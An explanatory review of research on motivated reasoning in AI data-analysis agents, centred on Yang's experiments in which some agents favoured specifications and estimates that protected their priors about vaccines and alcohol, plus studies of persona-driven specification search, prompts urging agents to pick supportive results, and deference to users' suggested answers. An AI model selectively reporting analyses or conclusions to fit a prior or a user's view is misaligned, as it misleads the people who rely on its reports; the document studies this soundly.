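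### When uneven checking improves accuracy

Extra checking after a conflicting result can make conclusions more accurate if it finds real errors. In the example of the 10,000 chemists testing water for lead, they are 90% sure that a sample contains lead, and one in ten of their instruments is faulty. If they all accept their first result, 950 of them will be wrong.

Suppose they inspect their instruments only after a "no lead" result, and the inspection always detects a fault. Those who find a fault ignore the result and report lead, as their prior suggests. Wrong reports fall from 950 to 550. Inspections after a "lead" result would still change no reports, so checking only the "no lead" results improves accuracy on these samples as much as checking every result would.

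However, more of the mistakes now favour the expected answer. The number of chemists who report lead when there is none rises from 95 to 145, because the original 95 errors go unchecked and the checks add 50 more. The number who miss lead that is present falls from 855 to 405.

The benefit also depends on the prior being right. If only half the samples contain lead but the chemists are still 90% sure of finding it, the same inspections leave the total number of wrong reports at 950. They raise the number of chemists who report lead that isn't there from 475 to 725, and lower the number who miss lead that is there from 475 to 225. Every fault the chemists find is still real, but in this case their checks only move the errors towards the answer they expected.

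## Do AI agents analyse longer when a result conflicts with their prior?

In Yang's experiments, three of the four AI agents ran more commands, on average, after a correct analysis that conflicted with their prior than after one that agreed with it. The difference was only about one to three commands, and Yang published no margins of error. The analyses the agents chose to report are better evidence that their priors influenced their work, although these could also have an innocent explanation.

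Earlier experiments often gave a model a character to play. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026), models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to judge evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer fit the persona's politics. Miao and colleagues also used personas to give their agents opposing beliefs. A model with a persona may only be acting the part, as instructed. Yang gave the agents no persona, so any beliefs that affected their analyses were ones they already had. The four agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

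### What the agents believed beforehand

Yang wrote three claims in each of three subject areas. The medical claims were that regular alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X" increases the risk of pharyngeal (throat) cancer. The election claims were that someone had rigged the 2024 presidential election in Venezuela, the United States or "Country X". The military claims were that Turkey would win decisively against Cyprus in 2028, China against Taiwan, or "State A" against an island called "State B".

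Before seeing any data, each agent read the claims two at a time and picked the likelier one. Each pair appeared in both orders, with nine versions of the question and three wordings of the claims:

**3 pairs × 2 orders × 9 questions × 3 wordings = 162 comparisons per subject area**

Yang converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking things from head-to-head contests. If two claims have scores θ₁ and θ₂, then

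**chance of picking the first claim = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)**

A lead of 2 points, for example, means the agent picks the higher-scoring claim about 88% of the time. All four agents ranked alcohol first and vaccination last. They also rated fraud as more likely in Venezuela than in the United States, and a Turkish victory as more likely than a Chinese one. The only irregularity was that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked State A's victory last, below China's.

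These scores measure how consistently an agent prefers one claim to another, not how likely it thinks either claim is. An agent that gave alcohol a 95% chance of causing throat cancer and vaccination a 0.1% chance would pick alcohol every time, but so could an agent that gave them 51% and 49%. The first agent is more realistic, because the evidence that alcohol causes throat cancer is strong. According to *Cancer Risk Associated with Alcohol and Tobacco Use*, a pooled analysis of 26 studies found that people who drank 25 grams of pure alcohol a day, roughly two drinks, had 1.75 times the usual risk of mouth and throat cancer.

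### The same records with different labels

In the main experiment, each agent analysed synthetic datasets under three frames, with no internet access:

**3 subject areas × 10 datasets × 3 frames × 5 repeats × 4 agents = 1,800 runs**

In the election task, the agents had to decide whether fraud had shifted the margin between two candidates by more than 0.5 percentage points. The true shift was about 0.9 points. In the military task, they had to decide whether the attacker's chance of a decisive victory was above 50%. The true chance was 58%. In both tasks, the agents tended to give higher estimates under the frame they had considered more likely beforehand. But Yang gives detailed figures on how the agents worked only for the medical task, where a second set of data reversed the correct answer.

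Each medical dataset contained 20,000 invented patient records. The agents had to estimate how much the exposure changed the odds of a throat cancer diagnosis, then answer yes or no to whether, in their "best causal interpretation", it affected the disease. Yang had built in a harmful effect that multiplied the odds by about 1.8 or 1.9. To find it, an agent had to adjust for patients' demographics and their health before the exposure, by comparing people who were alike in those respects.

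The records also included two variables measured after the exposure, namely how often each patient saw a doctor and how many medications each one took. Sick people see doctors more often, which is a reason to adjust for these variables, but the exposure may have changed them. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for variables of this kind is "almost always a bad idea".

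A small example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people have an exposure that inflames the throat, and 1,000 otherwise similar people do not. The inflammation causes some cancers and also sends people to the doctor, so 600 of the exposed people become frequent visitors, compared with 200 of the others. In both groups, 4% of frequent visitors and 1% of everyone else get cancer:

**cancers with the exposure = 600 × 4% + 400 × 1% = 28**

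**cancers without the exposure = 200 × 4% + 800 × 1% = 16**

The exposure has caused 12 extra cancers. But an analyst who adjusts for doctor's visits will compare exposed and unexposed people separately among frequent visitors and among everyone else. She will find the same cancer rate in both groups each time, 4% among frequent visitors and 1% among everyone else, and conclude that the exposure is harmless.

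The same mistake can also make a harmless exposure look dangerous. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated a population in which education raised women's risk of breast cancer through some routes but lowered it by making them less likely to smoke. These effects almost cancelled out, leaving an overall increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removed the protective route, and the apparent increase grew to 13 points.

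Yang used both kinds of mistake. In the original, "harmful-effect" design, adjusting for the follow-up variables hid a real effect. In a second, "null-effect" design, which added 600 runs, the exposure had no effect, but adjusting for the same variables made it look harmful. The prompt, the list of variables and the correct method stayed the same. Only the results changed, and with them the frame in which the correct result was unwelcome to a reasoner protecting its prior:

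| Design | Result of the correct analysis | Result after adjusting for follow-up variables | Prior that the correct result conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-effect | Exposure causes cancer | Weaker effect, or none | Vaccination is safe |
| Null-effect | Exposure has no effect | Exposure appears to cause cancer | Alcohol is harmful |

An agent that reacted to conflict with its prior would do more work under the vaccine frame in the first design and under the alcohol frame in the second, whereas one that was just more careful about vaccines would do more work under the vaccine frame in both.

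### Commands after the correct result

Here are the average numbers of commands that the agents ran after Yang's anchor, the first command that fitted the correct specification:

| Agent | Harmful effect, alcohol | Harmful effect, vaccine | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 | 4.48 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 | 19.24 | 17.56 | 14.24 |
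| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 | 4.18 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 | 5.18 | 4.80 | 5.14 |

In the harmful-effect design, all four agents did more work under the vaccine frame, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the null-effect design, all but GPT-5.6 Sol did more work under the alcohol frame, as expected if conflict with a prior makes agents search longer. For Claude and GLM, however, this difference was much smaller than in the harmful-effect design.

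Yang doesn't estimate how much of this comes from conflict and how much from the subject of vaccination, but the averages allow a rough calculation. Call the extra commands that an agent runs because the subject is vaccination the label effect, and those it runs because the result conflicts with its prior the conflict effect. Then, subtracting the alcohol average from the vaccine average in each design,

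**gap in the harmful-effect design = label effect + conflict effect**

**gap in the null-effect design = label effect − conflict effect**

The conflict effect is therefore half the difference between the two gaps, and the label effect is their average. For Claude, the gaps are 4.48 − 1.08 = 3.40 and 1.52 − 1.65 = −0.13, so the conflict effect is about 1.8 commands and the label effect is about 1.6.

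| Agent | Harmful-effect gap | Null-effect gap | Conflict effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.40 | −0.13 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.28 | −3.32 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.26 | −0.45 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Gemini had the largest conflict effect, and vaccination as a subject seems to have made no difference to it. But Gemini ran far more commands than the others regardless of what it found, so conflict added only about a fifth to its usual work. On this estimate, Claude would have done nearly half of its extra work on vaccines in the harmful-effect design regardless of the result.

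The calculation assumes that an agent reacts equally strongly to both kinds of conflict, but Claude's figures cast doubt on this. Three of its four averages lie between 1.08 and 1.65, and only the average for runs in which a vaccine appeared to cause cancer stands out. Claude may have been reacting to that one alarming finding rather than to conflict in general, since publishing it would do a lot of damage if it were wrong. GLM stands out only for finishing quickly when alcohol turned out to be harmful, so it may have stopped early because it found what it expected. The runs with exposure X would help to show whether conflict makes agents do more analysis or agreement makes them stop early, but Yang's table doesn't include them.

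### How firm the counts are

The averages are reported without margins of error, which can't be calculated without knowing how much individual runs varied. With 50 independent runs behind each average, the standard error of the conflict effect would be the standard deviation of the runs divided by √50. If Gemini's runs had a standard deviation of ten commands, the 95% interval around its conflict effect of 3.3 would be roughly 0.5 to 6.1. If the standard deviation were 15, the interval would include zero. The intervals are probably wider than this, because each set of 50 runs used only ten datasets, and five runs on the same dataset are not fully independent.

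The averages also leave out runs that never fitted the correct specification. This is the same kind of mistake as adjusting for follow-up visits, and it can spoil an experiment. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) illustrates the problem with an imaginary civics course that encourages students to vote. If researchers look only at students who have little interest in politics after the course, they will compare students whom the course failed to interest with students who never took it. The first group will contain more people who were never likely to vote, so the course could appear to discourage voting. Similarly, if the vaccine frame led some agents to avoid the correct specification altogether, the remaining vaccine runs might not be comparable with the alcohol runs.

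Few runs seem to be missing from the published averages. An average of whole numbers over 50 runs must be a multiple of 0.02. Fourteen of the 16 averages are, and the other two, 1.65 and 3.67, could come from 49 runs. So nearly every run probably reached the anchor. But the agents reached it at different stages of their work, and one that fitted the correct specification last would have had little left to do. The number of commands also doesn't measure the amount of work, since a single command can fit one model or twenty.

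### Which analysis the agents reported

How the agents used their extra commands is more revealing than how many they ran. At the end of each run, the agent had to name its preferred specification, and Yang also recorded the last one it fitted. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of these two specifications included a follow-up variable, with the alcohol figure first and the vaccine figure second.

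| Agent | Harmful effect: last fitted | Harmful effect: preferred | No effect: last fitted | No effect: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 / 52 | 6 / 66 | 8 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 / 10 | 0 / 8 | 20 / 6 | 12 / 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 / 52 | 40 / 72 | 22 / 4 | 20 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 0 |

When the correct analysis showed that a vaccine caused cancer, in 66% of runs Claude preferred a specification that adjusted for later doctor's visits. When the same numbers concerned alcohol, it did so in only 6%. In the null-effect design, where this adjustment would have made the vaccine look dangerous, Claude never preferred it. A general belief that vaccine studies should adjust for later visits should have led Claude to do so there too.

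GLM went further and reversed its preference between the two designs. It used the follow-up variables more for vaccines when these variables hid an effect, and more for alcohol when they created one. Gemini's preference also reversed, but this result rests on four vaccine runs in one design and six alcohol runs in the other. All three agents also showed a reversal in the last specification they fitted.

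Merely trying a specification with the follow-up variables is weaker evidence, because a careful analyst might fit one to see how much the answer changes. In the harmful-effect design, GLM tried one in every vaccine run and 48% of alcohol runs. In the null-effect design, where the follow-up variables would have made the vaccine look harmful, it tried them slightly more often for vaccines than for alcohol (64% and 59%). Claude showed the same pattern. So these two agents did try the analysis that conflicted with their prior about vaccines, but they were unlikely to finish with it and never preferred it.

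Yang found similar selection among the individual estimates. The agents often calculated several odds ratios in one run and had to pick one to report. In the harmful-effect design, agents in the alcohol runs often reported the high estimates from the correct specification, while those in the vaccine runs reported the lower ones from adjusting for the follow-up variables. In the null-effect design, agents in the vaccine runs reported the estimates close to no effect, and only those in the alcohol runs picked from the higher ones.

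A preference for statistically significant results would not explain this. AI agents do sometimes seem to have that preference. When Gunsilius and colleagues had agents redo a well-known study of the minimum wage, the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched over specifications. But a preference for significance alone would not lead an agent to favour the weaker estimate for vaccines and the stronger one for alcohol.

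It is also easier to judge whether these differences are due to chance. Claude's 6% and 66% are 3 and 33 of 50 runs, a difference of 60 percentage points with a standard error of about 7.5. Even if all five runs on each dataset had been identical, the standard error would be only about 17 points. The command counts don't allow such a calculation.

### When the verdict changes and the analysis does not

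The agents' yes-or-no answers differed more between exposures than their preferred specifications did. In the harmful-effect design, Claude, Gemini and GLM more often concluded that the exposure affected cancer when it was alcohol than when it was a vaccine, with gaps of 84, 70 and 88 percentage points. The gaps in their preferred specifications were 60, 8 and 32 points.

Gemini is the clearest example. Its gap of 70 points means it must have answered "no" in at least 70% of vaccine runs, but it preferred a specification with a follow-up variable in only 8%. So in at least 62% of vaccine runs, it avoided the misleading adjustment and still concluded that the vaccine had no effect. In most of these runs, its prior must have influenced how it interpreted the result, or some other part of the analysis, rather than whether it used the follow-up variables.

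In the null-effect design, Claude never preferred a follow-up variable, and its average odds ratio was nearly the same in every frame. Yet it concluded that the exposure affected cancer in 24% of alcohol runs, 12% of exposure X runs and none of the vaccine runs.

An unbiased reasoner could do this. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the vaccine causes throat cancer at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that alcohol does at 95%. For each, an analysis then finds evidence that is 50 times more probable if the exposure is harmful than if it isn't. The chance that the vaccine is harmful rises to only about 5%, so "no" is still the sensible answer, while the chance for alcohol rises to 99.9%. Yang accepts that agents may reasonably combine data with their priors in this way, and calls it Bayesian reasoning. The prompt's request for a causal interpretation even encouraged it. But someone who delegates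 an analysis often wants to know what the data show, and may not realise that the agent has added a strong opinion of its own.

### What an unbiased agent might do

The same agent would also have good reason to keep working after the vaccine result, because surprising results are more likely to be mistakes. An effect of 1.8 or 1.9 is close to what research on moderate drinking would suggest, but it would be astonishing for a vaccine. The command counts changed direction between the two designs, but sensible checking would have caused that change just as motivated reasoning would, so the counts can't distinguish the two.

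Choosing a specification is different, because a surprising result is not in itself a reason to replace a correct method with a faulty one. Yang argues that a Bayesian agent might treat alcohol and vaccines differently if it thought their causal structures differed, but that the difference in treatment would then be the same in both designs. The reversal between designs is therefore stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than the extra commands are.

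The argument assumes that an agent's view of the causal structure doesn't depend on its results, and an unbiased agent might let it. Data can't reveal whether a variable distorts the comparison from the start or is a consequence of the exposure, as *DoWhy* (2021), which describes software for causal analysis, explains. The analyst has to bring that knowledge from elsewhere. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the correct specification is right, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the follow-up variables stand in for some difference between patients that the other records missed. It also thinks that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the vaccine is harmful. In the harmful-effect design, the correct specification shows harm and the other shows none, so there are two ways to make sense of the results:

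**correct specification right, vaccine harmful: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009**

**follow-up specification right, vaccine harmless: 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999**

The second is 111 times more likely, so the agent should switch to the follow-up specification. In the null-effect design, the two specifications swap results, so the agent should stick with the correct one. If the agent is 95% sure that alcohol is harmful, it should instead keep the correct specification in the harmful-effect design and favour the follow-up specification by about two to one in the null-effect design. The agent's choices reverse even though it has no desires and makes no logical errors. Yang's argument says that a Bayesian's choices would not reverse in this way.

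This excuses the real agents only to the extent that it was reasonable to give the follow-up specification a 10% chance. Smit and colleagues write that adjusting for a later measurement might be worthwhile when researchers failed to measure something important before the exposure, but they urge extreme caution even then. Yang's records already included doctor's visits in the year before each patient entered the study, and the other visits were marked in the list of variables as coming from the follow-up period. The excuse is therefore weak for visits, and somewhat better for medications if the agents had no earlier count of those.

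An agent that reasoned this way could also mislead people without being biased. It would report an odds ratio near 1 as the result of a statistical analysis, even though it had chosen the analysis based on its prior. A reader who also doubted that vaccines cause cancer would take the number as independent support, and so count much the same prior twice.

Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right. Yang defines a motivated reasoner as one that selects evidence to protect a prior, and the traces show the selection much more clearly than its purpose.

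### Giving the agent less room to choose

If an agent's choices depend on uncertainty about the right method, removing that uncertainty should help. Yang tested this with GLM in the harmful-effect design. One variant of the prompt added a sentence specifying that the goal was to estimate the total causal effect of the exposure. The original prompt had left this open, so an analyst might have had a reason to adjust for later visits and medications, in order to estimate only the effect that did not pass through them. Another variant kept the added sentence and also made it clearer that both variables came after the exposure.

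| Task | "Yes" for vaccine | "Yes" for alcohol | Gap | Gap in odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 points | 0.41 |
| Goal stated | 28% | 100% | 72 points | 0.33 |
| Goal and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 points | 0.15 |

Clearer instructions reduced the gap in the odds ratio by more than 60%, but the gap in the verdicts by less than 40%. With both clarifications, GLM's estimates for vaccines came close to its estimates for alcohol, yet in more than half the runs it still rejected the idea that the vaccine affected cancer. This suggests that instructions about method mostly changed how GLM analysed the data and left much of its scepticism about the answer in place.

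The last variant also changed the description of the outcome from a recorded cancer diagnosis to cancer itself. People who see doctors more often are more likely to have an existing cancer diagnosed, which might seem a reason to adjust for visits when the outcome is a recorded diagnosis. GLM may therefore have responded to the new description as well as to the clearer timing. Yang reports these variants only for GLM. Claude relied on the follow-up variables for vaccines almost as often, but it might have reacted differently to the variants.

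### The agent that stayed the same

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the medical claims in the same order as the other agents, but it ran about five commands after the anchor whatever the subject or result, and never preferred a specification with a follow-up variable. Yang read its reasoning and found that it often applied a fixed rule, whether or not the results supported its prior. Its verdicts varied with the frame to a limited extent in the election task, but not in the harmful-effect design or the military task. So an agent's strong expectations need not determine how it analyses data.

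GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent but not reliable. In the null-effect design, it wrongly concluded that the exposure affected cancer in 26% of vaccine runs, 40% of exposure X runs and 32% of alcohol runs. Claude was wrong less often in every frame. A prior can improve accuracy when it is true, as Claude's and Gemini's did for the harmless vaccine, but can reduce accuracy when the true result contradicts it.

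Results for these four agents may not hold for their successors. By late September 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol (Willison, 2026).

Yang's agents also worked alone, and Yang suggests that a knowledgeable user might challenge a biased choice before the agent reached its conclusion. A randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gives some reason to doubt this. They asked 50 people with experience of causal analysis to work with an AI agent on a policy question. For each of four decisions about the analysis, the researchers secretly and randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants went along with the agent 86% of the time. When they explained their choices, 77% of them repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

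## Where else does bias enter an AI agent's search?

Bias can affect which analyses an AI agent tries, which result it reports, what evidence it looks up and what it concludes from that evidence. It can do so without changing how much work the agent does. In one experiment, agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing conclusions even though each had to fit exactly 100 statistical models.

In most of these experiments, the researchers or a user supplied the belief, whereas the agents in Yang's experiment ran extra commands after results that conflicted with priors they already had.

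### A hundred models each

Miao and colleagues studied four questions on which human researchers disagree. One was how immigration changes public support for welfare, and the others were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results before starting a new round. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

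In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them then grew from round to round, and it widened again when the agents chose what to report. Miao and colleagues split it into two parts:

**effect of exploration = gap in round 10 − gap in round 1**

**effect of selection = gap between reported results − gap in round 10**

Both parts were substantial on every question. The agents had their assigned beliefs from the start, but the gap appeared only once they could see which choices led to which results, and more searching allowed the bias to grow.

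On the immigration question, the most important choice was how to measure immigration. Controlling for the other choices, using the number of immigrants living in a country cut the odds of a positive estimate by almost 90%, while using the number arriving multiplied them by about five. Pro-immigration agents had roughly twice the odds of using arrivals that anti-immigration agents had.

The agents also interpreted similar results differently. Two of them saw almost the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took it as a sign that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. This looks like asymmetric search, but the extra check was sensible, and across all the agents' models that kind of comparison made a positive estimate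 slightly less likely. The pro-immigration agent may have been motivated to doubt the result without choosing the check most likely to help its side.

The two sides' final estimates of how welfare support changes with each percentage-point rise in immigration differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same data, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. Other researchers dispute the human result, and the agents' similar behavior doesn't settle that dispute. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare support. Opposing agents still disagreed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, with a gap of 0.008.

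Few of the reports contained obvious mistakes. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160. Human experts assessed a sample of 40, and 31 of those got a pass from most of their reviewers.

However, besides stating a belief, the pro-immigration prompt told the agent that it approached empirical analysis from that perspective, and the instructions for every round began by asking the agent to recall its perspective. The agents may have been playing a part, so the experiment is much better evidence of how a biased search can unfold than of how often agents search this way without an assigned perspective.

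### How unusual is the reported result?

Someone who reads only the final report can't see the other 99 models. To help with this, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", which measures how extreme a reported result is compared with the results of other defensible analyses. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks what other data might have shown. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks what other analyses might have shown:

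**m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high)**

To get other analyses for comparison, the researchers ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts, and recorded every model the agents fitted. Of roughly 6,000 models, 4,392 passed a review of their methods. Suppose only 66 of these gave a result as low as the one in a report. The m-value is twice that share, 2 × 66 / 4,392, or 0.03. One human team's analysis had an m-value of 0.03 even though its estimate was 12 times its standard error, which would make its p-value practically zero. Chance variation in the data could hardly explain that result, but few other ways of analysing the data would have produced one so extreme.

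If researchers picked their analyses at random from this set, their m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% would fall below 0.05. Of 897 human analyses, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But the human teams may also have gotten extreme results because they used methods that the agents seldom tried. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never used.

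An m-value also depends on the quality of the analyses in the comparison set. If most agents make the same mistake, the mistaken result looks typical and the correct one looks extreme. In Yang's medical task, for example, the correct result would have had a small m-value if the agents in the set had usually adjusted for later doctor's visits. The m-value also doesn't measure effort or motive. An analyst who fitted one unusual model would get the same m-value as one who tried a hundred models before choosing it.

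### When only the verdict changes

A stated belief had much less effect when Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt that first told it that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents' average estimates were −0.008 standard deviations with the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief prompt, a slight move away from the assigned belief. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two neutral runs and five belief runs, and Codex did so in three and four.

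These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect on the verdicts. Claude Code's increase was 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −8 to 38. The two experiments also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an assigned belief with no assigned belief, not with its opposite, and averaged over every model an agent fitted. That average leaves out the final choice of what to report, which was one of the two places where Miao and colleagues found bias.

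A third prompt asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs. Its estimates changed far less than its verdicts, and the share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from three to five.

Alizadeh and colleagues think that Claude Code reached supportive verdicts more often because it avoided setting a rule in advance for what would count as support. This can explain only part of the increase. The number of runs without a rule rose from nine to 12, while the number of supportive verdicts rose by 16. At least six of the eight runs that did set a rule also reached supportive verdicts, compared with none of the 11 that set one under the neutral prompt.

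A larger experiment also suggests that instructions matter more than beliefs. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports almost 5,000 analyses run with four models and three datasets, one of them about whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect on how often the agents supported it, while encouraging them to search for supportive results had a much larger effect. The share of supportive verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that most strongly encouraged such a search.

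An agent that obeys such an instruction may not itself be motivated to reach the conclusion. But someone who read its report without seeing the prompt would still be misled, and in Claude Code's case they would have had little warning from the number of models or the spread of estimates.

### Finding, opening and using evidence

Agents that search documents can miss opposing evidence, find it but not open it, or open it and still answer wrongly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) measured these stages separately, using 200 small collections of documents about invented people and works. Each collection came with a question, such as who wrote a particular set of tables. Three documents from the time named the correct author, and three later ones named somebody else. An agent could make up to eight searches and document openings before it had to answer.

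In some runs, the user added that they thought the wrong answer was right but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table shows how far three models' scores dropped at each stage, in percentage points, compared with runs where the user made no suggestion.

| Model | Found opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
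| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |

When the user suggested an answer, GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. It found some in 20.5% of those runs, compared with 76% of runs without a suggestion, but it always opened what it found. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but still gave the suggested answer in 45% of those runs, compared with 23% when the user had suggested nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

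Luna's problem may have come partly from how keyword search works. After a wrong suggestion, 79% of Luna's searches included the suggested name, up from 14%, and the search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents containing that name. Looking up the suggested answer is a reasonable way to start checking it, but an agent that never searches without the name may not learn that there is another candidate.

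Xiao and Yu then told the agents to search for evidence against their leading answer. This raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23, and both opened opposing evidence much more often. MiniMax M2.5 also opened it more often, by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, though it opened opposing evidence hardly more often than before. It already opened such evidence in most runs, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read.

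Xiao and Yu don't explain why MiniMax M2.5 got worse. Perhaps it sometimes already had the right answer, and the instruction led it to look for reasons to abandon that answer.

The wrong belief in this experiment came from the user, so the models may just have deferred to them. Xiao and Yu accept that their results could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with people). Some trust is reasonable, because people who suggest an answer often know something about the subject. Correct suggestions improved accuracy for most of the models.

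To test the models without a user's opinion, Xiao and Yu asked them to state their own hypothesis before searching. This had little effect on accuracy, and the only detected change was an improvement by GLM-5. That fits the idea that the models were deferring to users. But the models had no real basis for guessing about an invented author, so they may not have held their hypotheses with any confidence.

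### Bias without an assigned belief

Xiao and Yu found that some distortions occurred even when nobody suggested an answer. In a separate set of questions, they changed only the order of the first page of search results. Nine of the ten models were detectably more likely to choose the wrong answer, by between 8 and 66 points, when a document supporting it appeared above one supporting the right answer. When the models received all the relevant documents in full at the start, order detectably affected only one of the ten.

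Fruitless earlier work could also keep an agent on a failing strategy. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten fruitless steps and others an equally long record of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next changed its strategy in 87% of runs after the neutral record but in only 23.5% after the fruitless one. The effect was much smaller in most other models.

People sometimes persist with a failing plan to justify the effort they have already put into it. If the agents had a similar motive, they should have persisted more when the earlier work was their own. Xiao and Yu found no detectable difference in persistence when they described the work as the agent's own rather than somebody else's.

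Agents can also ignore evidence they have gathered. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 chemistry tasks, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. The agents disregarded some evidence in 68% of tasks and revised their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. These figures don't show a preference for one conclusion, because an agent might overlook supporting evidence just as often. The study also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

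An agent can reach a correct answer despite handling evidence poorly. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers took successful runs by question-answering agents, replaced one important tool output with a faulty one and let the agents continue. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, but in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually missed false evidence that was fluently written. An agent may therefore fail to check a false result because it looks normal, whether or not the result is welcome.

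### Testing a guess

Bias can also affect which tests an agent chooses. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by asking people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted the rule. Many people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. These fitted, but the real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one.

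Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this game to 11 models, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each model guessed a rule, tested three numbers, saw the result and guessed again, for 45 turns. The belief in question was the model's own current guess. Jhaveri and colleagues measured bias with a ratio that Wason had used:

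**ratio = tests that break the current guess / tests that fit it**

All 11 models had ratios below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, so they mostly tried numbers that fitted their guesses. Wason's participants averaged 1.79 when the first rule they announced was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the models instructions that psychologists had developed for people, such as to test the opposite of some property of their last example. Among the six models that used extended reasoning, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Results for the other five were mixed.

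However, when three of the models used extended reasoning, they solved more games but their ratios fell, so the ratio is an incomplete measure of good reasoning.

Testing numbers that fit a guess can also be the right approach. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that the best test depends on how the guess is wrong. Suppose the real rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a player guesses "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, and the answer "no" proves the guess wrong. Numbers that break the guess, such as 3, 2, 1, could never prove it wrong, because they also break the real rule. If the guess were too narrow instead of too broad, the player would need to try numbers that break it.

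Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticise Jhaveri and colleagues for not keeping track of this. They designed a game in which players would usually start with a guess that was too narrow. For example, a player might see three vertebrates when the hidden category was animals. A player who guessed "vertebrates" would learn nothing by trying three more vertebrates, but would find out that the category was wider by trying three insects.

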